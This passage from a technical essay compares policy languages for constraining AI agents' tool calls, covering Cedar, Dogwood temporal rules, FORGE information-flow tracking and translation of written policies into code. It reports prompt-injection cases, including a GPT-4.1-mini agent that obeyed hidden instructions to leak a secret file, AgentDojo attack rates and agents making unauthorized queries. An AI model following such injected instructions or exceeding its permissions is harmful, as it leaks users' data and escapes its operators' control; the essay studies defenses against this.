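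All three depend on the schema. If the bank's software passes data that don't match it, the guarantees no longer apply.

The equivalence check also treats an error in a condition as "false", since Cedar skips the rule in both cases. It therefore counts a prohibition that causes an error on unrecorded calls as equivalent to one that doesn't apply to them. To find rules that can cause errors, the bank needs a separate check, which Cedar's analysis library offers.

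### A rewrite that locked out the interns

The to-do-list example mentioned earlier, which Cutler and colleagues call TinyTodo, shows in detail how the solver finds a realistic mistake. Two of its rules matter most here. The first lets every user create lists and look up their own, and the second stops interns from creating lists:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
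  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
);

forbid (
  principal in Team::"interns",
  action == Action::"CreateList",
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
);
```

Two further rules give people access to lists that they own or that others have shared with them. Somebody then tries to simplify the policy by turning the prohibition into an exception. In effect, the new rule is:

```
permit (
  principal,
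  action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
)
unless { principal in Team::"interns" };
```

The tool compares the old and new policies separately for each action. For `CreateList`, both allow the request exactly when the user is not an intern, so the solver finds no difference. For `GetOwnedLists`, the old policy always allows the request, because the prohibition doesn't cover that action. The new policy allows it only if the user isn't an intern. The solver therefore has to find a user for whom

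true ≠ (the user is not in "interns")

and any intern will do. The counterexample is Aaron, an intern who asks to see his own lists. The old rules let him, and the new ones don't. Changing the exception to `principal in Team::"interns" && action == Action::"CreateList"` repairs the rule.

Even the repaired version is equivalent only in this particular policy. Cutler and colleagues left out one of TinyTodo's original rules, which lets administrators do anything. With that rule in place, the two versions would differ for an intern who is also an administrator. The old `forbid` would stop this person from creating a list, while the new exception would only fail to give permission, so the administrators' rule would still allow it. An author who checks a rewrite therefore has to compare the complete policies, since two interchangeable rules may no longer be equivalent once a third is added.

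### Measurements and later tools

Cutler and colleagues timed the analysis on TinyTodo and on two larger models, of permissions in Google Drive and GitHub. In each, they replaced rules that list several actions with separate rules for each action. This is correct unless the schema places a further action under one of those listed, because `in` covers such an action and `==` does not. The researchers added one to create a faulty version. The table gives the median times for encoding and solving, added together:

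| Rewrite | GitHub | Google Drive | TinyTodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60.9 ms | 45.3 ms | 119.6 ms |
| Faulty | 70.8 ms | 54.5 ms | 133.5 ms |

Their headline average of 75.1 milliseconds is close to the mean for the correct rewrites. The faulty ones average about 86 milliseconds, mainly because the extra action requires another solver run. Both times are short enough for the check to run whenever somebody saves a rule, but all three policies are small and the researchers chose them.

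They also found that Cedar decided single requests 28.7 to 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships, and 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego. For each data point, they timed 100,000 random requests, with all the data already in memory.

The researchers acknowledge two ways in which the comparison favours Cedar. OpenFGA's in-memory storage is mainly a debugging aid, and its developers have not optimized it. All three applications also depend on chains of groups or folders, which Cedar supports directly but Rego must work out for each request. Rego would have scaled much better if the chains had been prepared in advance. Even so, a caller waiting for the bank's agent would not notice the difference. With 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the median request in the Google Drive model took Cedar 5 millionths of a second and Rego 676.

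In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that the translation was sound and complete, and were still checking the proof in Lean. Torlak's 2026 paper presents the machine-checked version, along with five verified analyses that AWS uses. Working on the proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation. The analyses took less than 20 milliseconds to build a formula and less than 40 milliseconds to solve it, and they found possible authoring mistakes in three of eight sets of example policies. The proof does not cover the solver, so a bug there could still produce a wrong answer.

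The production engine is a separate program, written in Rust for speed. Its developers test it by running millions of random inputs through both the Rust program and the Lean model and comparing the results. In a 2024 talk, Torlak reported that this testing had found 26 bugs and that failed proofs had revealed six more. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes to close the gap between model and production program by generating the checking program directly from the rules, along with a machine-checked proof that the two match. This works only for a language narrower than Cedar. The paper concedes that its approach, like Cedar's, shifts the need for trust elsewhere rather than removing it.

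AWS released the symbolic compiler as open source in June 2025, so developers outside the company can now run the analysis themselves (AWS News, *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, 2025). The release includes a command-line tool that compares policies and detects conflicts, redundant rules and unintended changes. These tools are also useful for policies written by a language model. *AutoCedar* sets the requirements before the model starts writing, then uses the compiler to compare the model's policies with those requirements. Mondl and colleagues included an automatic check for contradictions in the system that translated the medical policy. Such a check can reject rules that permit nothing, but it would accept the arbitrary limit of 50 records because that limit contradicts no other rule.

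### The case for a richer language

Rego, which is based on Datalog, lets authors write much of what Cedar leaves out. They can search through data, match complicated text patterns, and define their own ways of combining rules, such as a vote among several departments. The frozen-account rule would be easy to write because a Rego rule can check each linked account. A company that checks its server configurations might want to require that every program in a file come from an approved source. Cedar can do this if the sources are a fixed list, but not if it has to match each source against a pattern.

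Richer languages can also keep the whole policy in one place. An auditor can read in the Rego version how the bank decides that a linked account is frozen, but the Cedar version contains only the name `linkedFrozen`, so the auditor has to find the code that computes it. Analysis that covers every rule but not the code that computes their inputs may make the policy seem safer than it is.

Cutler and colleagues reply that Rego's freedom has drawbacks besides making analysis harder. Rego has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so each author decides how to represent them, and readers have to work out what the author chose. Small changes to a rule can also slow it down unexpectedly. Rego's documentation advises authors to keep to a "linear fragment" of the language, but Cutler and colleagues complain that it doesn't define the fragment precisely. Rego users can also prepare group memberships in advance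 for speed, which moves logic out of the policy and into the application, just as Cedar's restrictions do.

Their argument that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build is weaker than it may appear. It relies on the fact that equivalence is undecidable for Datalog programs in general, but many Rego policies only compare a few fields. A tool could analyse those policies and answer "unknown" for the rest. Researchers have built partial tools of this kind for XACML. Margrave gives reliable answers for a limited part of the language, while another tool covers a different part but can both miss real problems and raise false alarms. Policy authors who use such a tool have to know which rules it covers, and a small edit can move a rule outside that coverage.

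The argument for a small language is stronger for AI agents than for most software. AWS points out that checking an agent's tool calls works only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent. Among the bank's rules, R1 needs only comparisons, and so does R5 once a detector has supplied a score. Neither would benefit from loops. R2, R3 and R4 need access to earlier events, which plain Cedar lacks. Dogwood adds it but makes policies somewhat harder to analyze. The frozen-account rule can stay in Cedar as long as somebody tests the code that computes `linkedFrozen`.

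## Rules about history, duties and the flow of information

Suppose the two holders of a joint account call the bank separately, and at 14:10 each asks the agent to transfer $800 from the account. One passed the identity check for that account at 14:02, and the other hasn't taken it. R2 allows only the verified caller's transfer, but both requests have the same agent, tool, inputs and time. Plain Cedar gives identical requests the same verdict, so it cannot express R2 using the request alone. R3 and R4 have the same problem because R3 depends on approvals and R4 on the amounts of earlier transfers.

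The bank's software could track these things and pass the engine a field such as `context.minutesSinceCheck`, but then part of each rule would be in program code, as with `linkedFrozen`. To express the whole rule, a language needs a timestamped record of past events, and conditions that can search it, count events and add up their values.

### A logic for the past

Dogwood's conditions about past events are based on a subset of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), according to InfoQ. Computer scientists have long used this logic to check system logs against policies. Each formula is true or false at a particular position in a record of events. The logic is temporal because its operators refer to other positions, metric because those operators can have time limits, and first-order because variables can link the account in one event to the same account in another.

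Number the positions in the record 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let tᵢ be the time at position i. Two operators cover most rules about the past:

- "Once within b, φ" is true at position i if φ is true at some position j ≤ i with tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ b.
- "φ since within b, ψ" is true at position i if ψ is true at some position j ≤ i with tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ b, and φ is true at every position after j, up to and including i.

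R2 then becomes a formula that must be true at every position, for every account a:

transfer(a) ⇒ once within 15 minutes, verified(a)

Dogwood writes "once" as `formerly`. The "since" operator is useful for repairing R3. As translated earlier, R3 lets a single approval at 14:00 cover a refund of the charge at 14:05 and a second refund of the same charge at 14:10, because both have a matching approval in the last 30 minutes. AWS has a pattern for approvals that work only once, which would look like this for the bank:

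```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  !Action::"issue_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.charge: context.input.charge
  }
  since within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.charge: context.input.charge,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The exception now requires that no refund of the charge has succeeded since the approval. The first pattern matches a `response` because the current call is already in the record as a `request`. If the pattern matched a `request`, every refund would block itself.

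Privacy researchers used temporal logic to express written rules long before there were AI agents. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Helen Nissenbaum expressed parts of American privacy law as formulas about who sends what kind of information, about whom, and to whom. One formula allows a website to collect data from a child only if a parent has consented after receiving a privacy notice and has not since withdrawn that consent. Their norms combine much as Cedar's rules do. A message needs at least one norm that allows it and must satisfy every norm that restricts it.

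### How Cedar reads the result

Cedar still makes the final decision in Dogwood. The interpreter first works out each temporal condition from the event history and puts the answer in a field of the request's context, which Cedar then reads like any other field. R2's temporal condition, shown earlier, requires a successful check of the same account in the last 15 minutes. Once the interpreter has settled that, the rule that Cedar evaluates looks roughly like this (the field name is invented):

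```
permit (principal, action == Action::"initiate_transfer", resource)
when { context.verifiedRecently };
```

For the joint account, `verifiedRecently` is true in one caller's session and false in the other's, so Cedar no longer receives identical requests.

R4 needs a sum. Adapted from AWS's translation, it reads:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"initiate_transfer", resource)
when temporal {
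  exists (moved: Long). (
    (sum x for (x: Long), (pos: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 12h (
        Action::"initiate_transfer"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: x
        } && tp(pos)
      )
    )) == moved && moved > 50000
  )
};
```

The inner pattern matches every transfer request from the last 12 hours and binds its amount to `x`. The term `tp(pos)` gives the request's position in the record. The sum runs over pairs of an amount and a position, so two transfers of $10,000 both count. The rest of the rule assigns the sum to `moved` and compares it with the cap.

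This is a lot of notation for one sentence of prose. InfoQ lists shorter forms, including `count_within`, `sum_within` and `count_distinct_within`, which counts different values. That last form works only if the data contains the values to be counted. If the bank wanted two supervisors to approve very large refunds, the rule could count approvals but not supervisors, because `request_approval` returns only "approved" or "not approved". One supervisor who approved twice would therefore satisfy the rule.

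### Three transfers at once

R4 adds up `request` events, so parallel calls can't slip past it. AWS's three simultaneous $2,000 transfers, mentioned earlier, show the difference under a cap of $5,000:

| Transfer | Sum of requests | Verdict | Sum of responses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | $2,000 | Allow | $0 | Allow |
| second | $4,000 | Allow | $0 | Allow |
| third | $6,000 | Deny | $0 | Allow |

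Under the rule that sums responses, the agent moves $6,000. By the time that rule would deny a fourth transfer, the money has gone.

This can happen even though AWS's service handles only one authorization request per session at a time, because the engine can decide on all three transfers, one after another, while the first is still settling.

Ordinary testing can miss the mistake. A careful author might notice that a sum of responses leaves out the current transfer, and add its amount to the total. The rule then works if a tester sends the three transfers one by one and waits for each to settle, because the total at the third is $4,000 plus $2,000 and the engine denies it. But if all three arrive together, each total is $0 plus $2,000, and all three pass.

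Counting requests also has a drawback, because the count includes transfers that fail. If the bank's software permits a transfer of $30,000 and then fails to carry it out, the request stays in the record. A second attempt brings the total to $60,000, so R4 blocks the customer for up to 12 hours even though no money has moved.

The one-use approval has the same weakness as the sum of responses. If the agent sends two simultaneous refunds of the same approved charge, both pass because neither has succeeded yet. Replacing `response` with `request` wouldn't fix this, because then no refund would pass. The bank could add a rule that forbids a second refund request for the same charge within 30 minutes, but this would also block a legitimate retry after a failure. The refund software is a better place to prevent double refunds.

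### What the history costs

Policy authors who use temporal conditions lose the automated analysis that Cedar was designed for. InfoQ reports that Cedar's tools do not support these conditions, and that AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for this reason. An author could still analyze the Cedar part of a rule by treating each temporal condition as an unknown true-or-false field. But the analysis would then include impossible histories, such as one in which the caller passed a check in the last 15 minutes but not in the last 30.

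AWS's own examples show why this loss matters. Its launch post has sample rules for an agent that helps advisers manage clients' investments. One caps trades at $60,000 per session, and another requires a market price no more than 30 seconds old. Both are `permit` rules for the same action, so if the bank loads both, a trade over the cap goes through as long as the price is fresh. A third rule is meant to stop the agent from trading once the adviser has been silent for 15 minutes, but its code does the reverse and permits trading *unless* the adviser has interacted in that time. These are presumably slips in an illustration, but no type check would reject either of them, so rule authors have to rely on testing to find them. AWS lets authors run a new temporal rule in a mode that only logs its verdicts, so they can compare those verdicts with what they expected before enforcing the rule.

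Evaluation can also slow down as the record grows, by an amount that depends on the rule. For R2, an engine needs to store only the latest successful check of each account. For R4, it has to store every transfer from the last 12 hours, because each one must be removed from the total when it becomes 12 hours old. AWS limits each policy to three temporal operators and each engine to 25 temporal policies. The bank's three rules fit easily within these limits, but the rules in a long compliance document might not.

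A new session still resets R4's total. AWS combines the session ID with the user's identity, which at least stops one user from using another's approvals by presenting the same ID. AWS's launch post and documentation differ on what happens when a request arrives without an ID. According to the launch post, the service generates one, which would give the request an empty history and reset the total. According to the documentation, the request fails. The bank should test this before relying on R4.

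Someone also has to keep the record trustworthy, which AWS's service does for its customers. According to InfoQ, the code repository lists requirements for anyone who runs Dogwood themselves: trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and strict separation between one customer's history and another's. The interpreter AWS released in August was only for exploring the language. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood Local Engine.

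### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The agent breaks R2, R3 or R4 at a definite moment, when it makes a tool call that the engine could have refused. The rule "If a customer reports fraud, the agent must file a dispute" has no such moment. An agent that hasn't filed a dispute yet may still do so, so the record never contains a violation, however long it becomes.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made this distinction precise in 1985. A safety property is a rule that can be violated only after finitely many events, and no later event can repair the violation. A liveness property is a rule that any finite record of events can still satisfy if the right events follow. They proved that every property of a sequence of events combines a safety property and a liveness property. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that bases its decisions on the events so far, and can intervene only by stopping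 the program, can enforce only safety properties. If such a monitor stopped an agent for not having filed a dispute, it might stop one that was about to file.

A deadline turns the duty into a safety property. If the agent must file within two days, then by the end of the second day it has either complied or broken the rule. A policy engine still can't enforce the rule, because the violation is a missing call. The engine has nothing to refuse, so it can only report the failure.

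Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study enforcers that can cause some actions as well as suppress others, and ask which MFOTL policies each kind of enforcer can enforce. Such an enforcer could file the dispute itself shortly before the deadline, but it would need a description of the dispute, which `file_dispute` takes from the agent. Causing an action works best when its inputs can be derived from the record, as with a standard notice to the fraud team.

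If the engine can only refuse actions, a policy author can often turn a duty into a condition on an action the agent will try to take later. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a policy that blocks a coding assistant from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit. The bank could similarly block further refunds on an account until the agent has filed the dispute. This has an effect only if the agent tries to issue another refund. If the caller hangs up first, the dispute remains unfiled.

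Dogwood's developers plan to add rules about what must eventually happen, but those rules will have the same limit unless the engine can also act.

### Duties and their waiver

A language can still make duties explicit, so that somebody can follow them up. The Rei family of policy languages has four kinds of statement: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. An obligation requires an action, usually after some event. Unlike a permission, which allows an action, a dispensation waives an obligation in particular circumstances, so that a required action becomes optional.

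Suppose the agent must notify the fraud team within a day of any refund on an account under fraud review, unless the fraud team itself asked for the refund. In Cedar, the bank can permit or forbid the notification but cannot require it. In a language with obligations, the refund creates a duty with a deadline. The engine must keep that duty open until the agent fulfils it, a dispensation removes it or the deadline passes. Writing the exception as a dispensation leaves the wording of the original duty unchanged, so a compliance officer can read the two sentences separately.

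A 2026 version of Rei for AI agents applies such rules to both tool calls and messages between agents. A logic engine outside the language model evaluates the rules. The policies use OWL, a language for describing classes of things and how they relate, so a duty concerning payment cards can cover debit cards without naming them. This version's designers argue that XACML, Rego and Cedar deal only with permissions and prohibitions. That slightly understates XACML, which can attach an instruction to a verdict, such as "permit, and write this to the log". But the surrounding software carries out such an instruction along with the verdict, whereas a duty such as notifying the fraud team may be fulfilled hours later.

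The case for this version of Rei rests on worked examples of rules that other engines cannot express. The examples show that the language can express more, but not that agents fulfil more of their duties, and an agent can ignore an obligation that the engine only records.

### Where information came from

Some rules depend on what influenced an action, which the order of events doesn't show. Suppose the bank gives its agent a tool for emailing merchants about disputed charges. A merchant's reply could contain hidden instructions to send back the customer's account details. A rule about order could forbid all emails to outsiders once the agent has read an account record, but that would also block harmless questions to merchants.

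FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records influence instead. It keeps a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and it draws an edge from one node to another if the first may have influenced the second. Datalog rules then follow the edges. In the notation used earlier for supervisors, the main example looks like this:

```
tainted(E) if untrusted_input(E)
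tainted(E) if depends_on(E, F) and tainted(F)

secret(E) if sensitive_input(E)
secret(E) if depends_on(E, F) and secret(F)

deny(A) if external_send(A) and tainted(A) and secret(A)
```

The merchant's reply is untrusted and the account record is sensitive. If the agent reads both and then writes an email, the email depends on both, so FORGE marks it as tainted and secret and blocks it. The rules for `tainted` and `secret` are recursive, so they can follow influence through any number of steps. Cedar excludes recursion to keep its analysis decidable. FORGE's developers accept that some questions about recursive policies will have no automatic answer.

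FORGE cannot detect which parts of a conversation a language model used, so it treats each reply as depending on every message the model received. For a single agent with one long conversation, this works much like a rule about order, because everything after a merchant's reply is tainted. The graph helps more when several agents work at once. In MALADE, a system that looks for links between drugs and health problems, some agents may query the American drug regulator's data only with a supervisor's approval. FORGE can check that the approval belongs to the agent instance making the query rather than to another instance running alongside it.

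In 15 trials without FORGE, MALADE's agents made 40 unauthorized queries. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The agents had to request the missing approvals and try again, which raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. In another test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent summarized a document containing hidden instructions to leak a top-secret file. The agent followed them in all five trials, even though its prompt warned against leaks. FORGE prevented every leak, and the agent could still email a harmless summary. Five trials with a small, older model are weak evidence of how often current agents would be fooled, but FORGE's ability to block the leak doesn't depend on the model.

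On τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark with the airline policy, FORGE enforced Datalog translations of the written rules. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. A typical authorization took less than a millisecond.

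The most informative test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The agent was GPT-4o, and every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
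| filter that limits the available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the conversation. This stops nearly all attacks but also prevents half of the work the agent would otherwise finish. For each action, the provenance policy checks whether the user asked for it and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. It restores much of the lost work and is almost as secure, but it still lowers the task completion rate by about 21 percentage points when nobody is attacking. The tool filter lowers the rate by half as much but lets through about three times as many attacks. A bank choosing between them would have to weigh refusing customers' requests against the risk of stolen data.

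FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence. In the AgentDojo runs, it did not check the agent's final answer to the user. When the researchers excluded attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, the attack rate under the provenance policy fell to 0.2%, and all the remaining successes were in final answers. The bank's agent mostly talks to callers, so the bank would have to route those replies through the monitor too.

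## Translating a written policy into the language

Most of the bank's rules have already appeared in Cedar or Dogwood, and nearly every translation settled a question that the prose left open, such as whether an identity check had to succeed, what period counted as "recent", or which account a count belonged to. A translator who overlooks such a question still answers it, because the formula is incomplete without an answer. Translating a policy therefore means interpreting it, whether a programmer, a lawyer or a language model does it.

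### A statute as a logic program

In 1986, Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which turned much of a 1981 statute on citizenship into rules that a computer could run. The Act's first subsection looks like an ideal candidate. A person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. In the notation used earlier for supervisors, that becomes:

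```
becomes_citizen(X, D) if
  born_in_uk(X, D) and act_in_force(D) and
  parent(P, X) and citizen_or_settled(P, D)
```

Here `D` is the date of birth. The definition of `parent` depends on section 50, much later in the Act, which as originally enacted recognized a man as a child's father only if the child was legitimate. A translator who works through the Act in order will probably write an ordinary definition of `parent` and have to replace it later.

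The second subsection is harder to translate. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Sergot and colleagues treated the contrary as not shown whenever the program failed to prove it from its facts. This reading suits a computer, but it makes a child's citizenship depend on what a clerk has entered so far. The rule also needs a value for `D`, but the child's date of birth may be unknown. The translator could use the day the child was found or an estimated birth date, and the subsection doesn't specify which.

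These decisions arise because a program needs a definite value where an English sentence can omit one, and none of them involves a vague word.

### Code beside the statute

Catala, the language with built-in exceptions, has a working method that makes such decisions easier to see. Translators follow the structure of the statute, so that each legal paragraph has its own piece of code (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, *Catala*, 2021). A reader who doubts a line of code can check the paragraph it came from, and when parliament amends a paragraph, the team knows which code to revise.

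The translator first lists everything the policy leaves implicit. For example, Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the last five years. The section never lists the data needed to decide a case, such as the periods of ownership and residence or the date of an earlier sale. In Catala, the translator declares this data before writing any rules.

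Later paragraphs change earlier ones. The limit rises to $500,000 for married couples who meet certain conditions. A surviving spouse who sells within two years of the death also gets the higher limit if the conditions were met immediately before the death. A program that stores "conditions met" as a single true-or-false value can't express this, because the rule depends on whether the conditions were met on an earlier date. The bank would have the same problem with a rule that depends on whether an account was in good standing when the customer opened a dispute.

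Lawyers helped design Catala's syntax and confirmed that its long keywords, which many programmers would find tedious, made the code easier for them to read. Merigoux and colleagues report that translating a statute prompted discussions between lawyers and programmers that helped them better understand what the legislators intended. The work also uncovered a bug in the official program for French family benefits.

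The French military's payroll has 174 bonuses and supplements. The contractors who tried to modernize the system worked without any connection to the people who knew the military statutes. Some families received a three-cent paycheck, others learned years later that they owed the state large sums, and the military scrapped the system.

When a lawyer helps translate the policy, someone qualified decides how to interpret it. But the code still contains only one reading, and another lawyer might have chosen a different one.

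### One month after 31 January

A programming library can easily make such a choice about dates without anybody noticing. Suppose the bank's document allows customers to dispute a charge within one month of the statement, and a statement is dated 31 January 2027. There is no 31 February, so the deadline could be 28 February or 1 March, and a dispute filed on 1 March is on time only under the second reading.

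Common software gives different results when adding years to a leap day. In *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) added two years to 29 February 2004. Java's date library returned 28 February 2006, while a standard command-line tool returned 1 March 2006. Python's standard date module doesn't support adding months.

Under Section 121, if a husband died on 29 February 2004 and his widow sold their home on 1 March 2006, Java's date would make the sale a day late and limit her exclusion to $250,000, while the other tool's date would let her exclude up to $500,000.

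Monat and colleagues separate the calculation into two steps. Adding years or months first produces a date that may not exist, such as 31 February. A rounding step then deals with it in one of three ways:

- Rounding down gives the last day of the month, 28 February.
- Rounding up gives the first day of the next month, 1 March.
- Strict rounding reports an error.

They call a date calculation ambiguous if strict rounding reports an error. The result also depends on when the program rounds. If it adds one year and one month to 29 February 2020 before rounding, it gets 29 March 2021, which needs no rounding. If it rounds up after adding the year, it gets 1 March 2021, and adding the month then gives 1 April 2021. Their library rounds only once, after adding both, because adding a year should have the same effect as adding twelve months.

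Laws treat dates differently, so the library lets its users choose a rounding mode. French civil procedure rounds deadlines down. Some European Community acts treat a month as 30 days, and India's Supreme Court held that the length of a month varies for customs purposes.

Most ambiguous dates never affect a result. If the widow had sold the house in June 2005, both calculations would have given her the higher limit. The researchers therefore built a tool that analyses a program without running it and looks for places where the choice of rounding could change the outcome. It also suggests which inputs cause the difference, such as a death on 29 February. The tool found several such ambiguities in a Catala version of the French housing benefits. For each one, a lawyer still has to decide which rounding the law requires.

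R1 to R5 avoid the problem because they count in minutes and hours. Other parts of the bank's document may not.

### When several people encode the same text

A single translation doesn't show how many others were possible. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti examined this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, using speed limits, which seem to leave little to interpret. Two of them presented the paper at a robotics and law conference at Stanford, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

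Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which a sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. They all received the same speed data and a dataset of speed limits. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while others worked with a specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

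According to Practical Ethics, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether five minutes of speeding, with a reading every second, was one offence or 300. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin, since police officers usually tolerate 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. Some students who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

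The researchers concluded that such code is unbiased when it runs but contains whatever bias its programmers put in. They recommended a written specification and rigorous testing. The students had little or no legal training, so lawyers might agree more often.

A smaller experiment in Australia in late 2020 suggests that legal training doesn't remove the problem. Three legally trained research assistants, who had worked together before, separately encoded four sections of the Australian Copyright Act. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on a shared list of terms, then encoded three other sections. The organizers divided the number of terms and rules each pair of coders had in common by the average number per coder. They recalculated the figures after tidying up spelling, verb tenses and faulty rule structures.

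| | Week 1, separate terms | Week 2, shared list of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in common, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms in common, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules in common, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules in common, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The meeting probably helped, but the coders worked on different sections each week, and three people are too few to generalize from. The figures also exaggerate the disagreement because they compare how the rules are written, not the answers they give. One coder excluded computer programs from a rule about commercial rental by adding "not a computer program" to its conditions. Another wrote a general rule and an exception. The two versions give the same answers, but the comparison counts them as different.

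Other differences did affect the meaning. One coder treated "research or study" as a single purpose, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. The Act lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three coders recorded these as ordinary facts instead of obligations.

The bank starts closer to the second week because its schema already supplies a shared vocabulary. It still needs to record why a translator chose one reading. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability by design* that translating a legal text into formal rules implicitly involves explaining the text. If the translator writes that explanation down, a colleague can dispute it without first reconstructing it from the code.

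### Translation by language model

Encoding a policy by hand is slow. According to anecdotal reports, a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of legal text a day, and many coders burn out. This makes a language model attractive as a translator, particularly for a company whose rules already exist in prose.

AWS's authoring tool divides the document into separate rules, sets aside those that the language can't express, translates the rest into Dogwood, and validates the result. Its input is the document, the tool schema, and a list of the text detectors and identity data that rules may use. AWS advises authors to remove background and reasons from the document first, because the tool is meant to translate rules, not summarize text.

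Sorting the sentences before translating them makes the tool less likely to turn an inexpressible one into a valid rule that enforces the wrong thing, like the two-phrase filter for R6, although the sorting can also contain mistakes.

During validation, a compiler checks that each rule has the right form and uses only names from the schema. If it rejects a rule, the tool translates the sentence again using the error messages, up to a fixed number of times. AWS describes validation as the only part of the process that doesn't depend on judgment, but warns that it doesn't confirm that a rule means what its author intended.

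One of AWS's own examples shows why the warning is needed. The written sentence limits the agent to three attempted refunds per account per hour. AWS comments that this wording leaves nothing to infer, since even a denied refund counts. But the translation counts `request` events, and AWS's documentation suggests that these exclude denied calls, as with R4.

Suppose the agent asks for a $900 refund at 14:00, and R3 denies it because no supervisor has approved the charge. The agent then issues small refunds on the same account at 14:05, 14:10 and 14:15. As the sentence is written, the refund at 14:15 is the fourth attempt, so the engine should deny it. If the documentation is right, the engine counts only three requests and allows it. That result is wrong, even though the author used the precise word that AWS recommends and the rule passes validation.

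A translator can also ask the author what a sentence means. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that does this before it finalizes a policy. A language model writes the policy as a program, along with formal conditions that the program must satisfy. The system then looks for ambiguities and unstated assumptions in these drafts and asks the user about them. If nobody is available to answer, it chooses the reading that seems most plausible in context.

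After that, the system writes tests and revises the program until it passes them. Finally, a verifier tries to prove that whenever the program starts in a state satisfying the preconditions, it finishes in one satisfying the postconditions. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample and the model tries again.

The questions can clarify what the request means, but only if the model notices the ambiguity. The proof shows only that the program satisfies its conditions. Since a model derives both the program and the conditions from the same request, it may misread "attempt" the same way in each, and the proof can still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues also use a language model at run time to extract the program's inputs from the agent's data, so a verified program can still return a wrong verdict if the model extracts the wrong account or amount.

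### What a block rate measures

Mondl and colleagues translated the 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, one of the few such attempts with published results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules, and Cedar's own tools checked them for errors in form, violations of the schema, rules that can never apply and contradictions. Another language model compared the rules with the original prose and a scoring guide, and a further call to that model checked its judgment. Gemini received comments from both checks and tried again.

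Hong and colleagues had earlier written program checks by hand for 23 of the 88 rules. The table breaks down the replay in which Mondl and colleagues applied their Cedar rules to recorded runs. Each row is based on 300 runs of ordinary tasks.

| Recorded agents | Runs that broke one of the 23 rules | Runs with an attempted write | Of these, blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain web requests | 39% | 89 | 89 |
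| Typed tools | 23% | 84 | 79 |
| Typed tools with the hand-written checks | 0% | 86 | 85 |

In the last row, the hand-written checks had already prevented every violation of the 23 rules, but Cedar would still have stopped all but one of the runs that tried to change a medical record. Mondl and colleagues interpret the runs Cedar would have stopped as violations of the rest of the policy.

But the blocks could equally come from rules that are too strict. A single rule forbidding every write would have blocked all 259 runs with an attempted write, compared with the 253 that the translated policy blocked. To separate violations from harmless actions, someone has to judge whether the prose policy forbids each blocked action, and the replay doesn't include those judgments.

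Some results suggest that the Cedar policy is too strict. In replays of tasks designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy, Cedar blocked all 99 runs with an attempted write. A policy that distinguished well between harmful and harmless writes would normally block far fewer writes in ordinary tasks, unless agents break the policy nearly every time they write.

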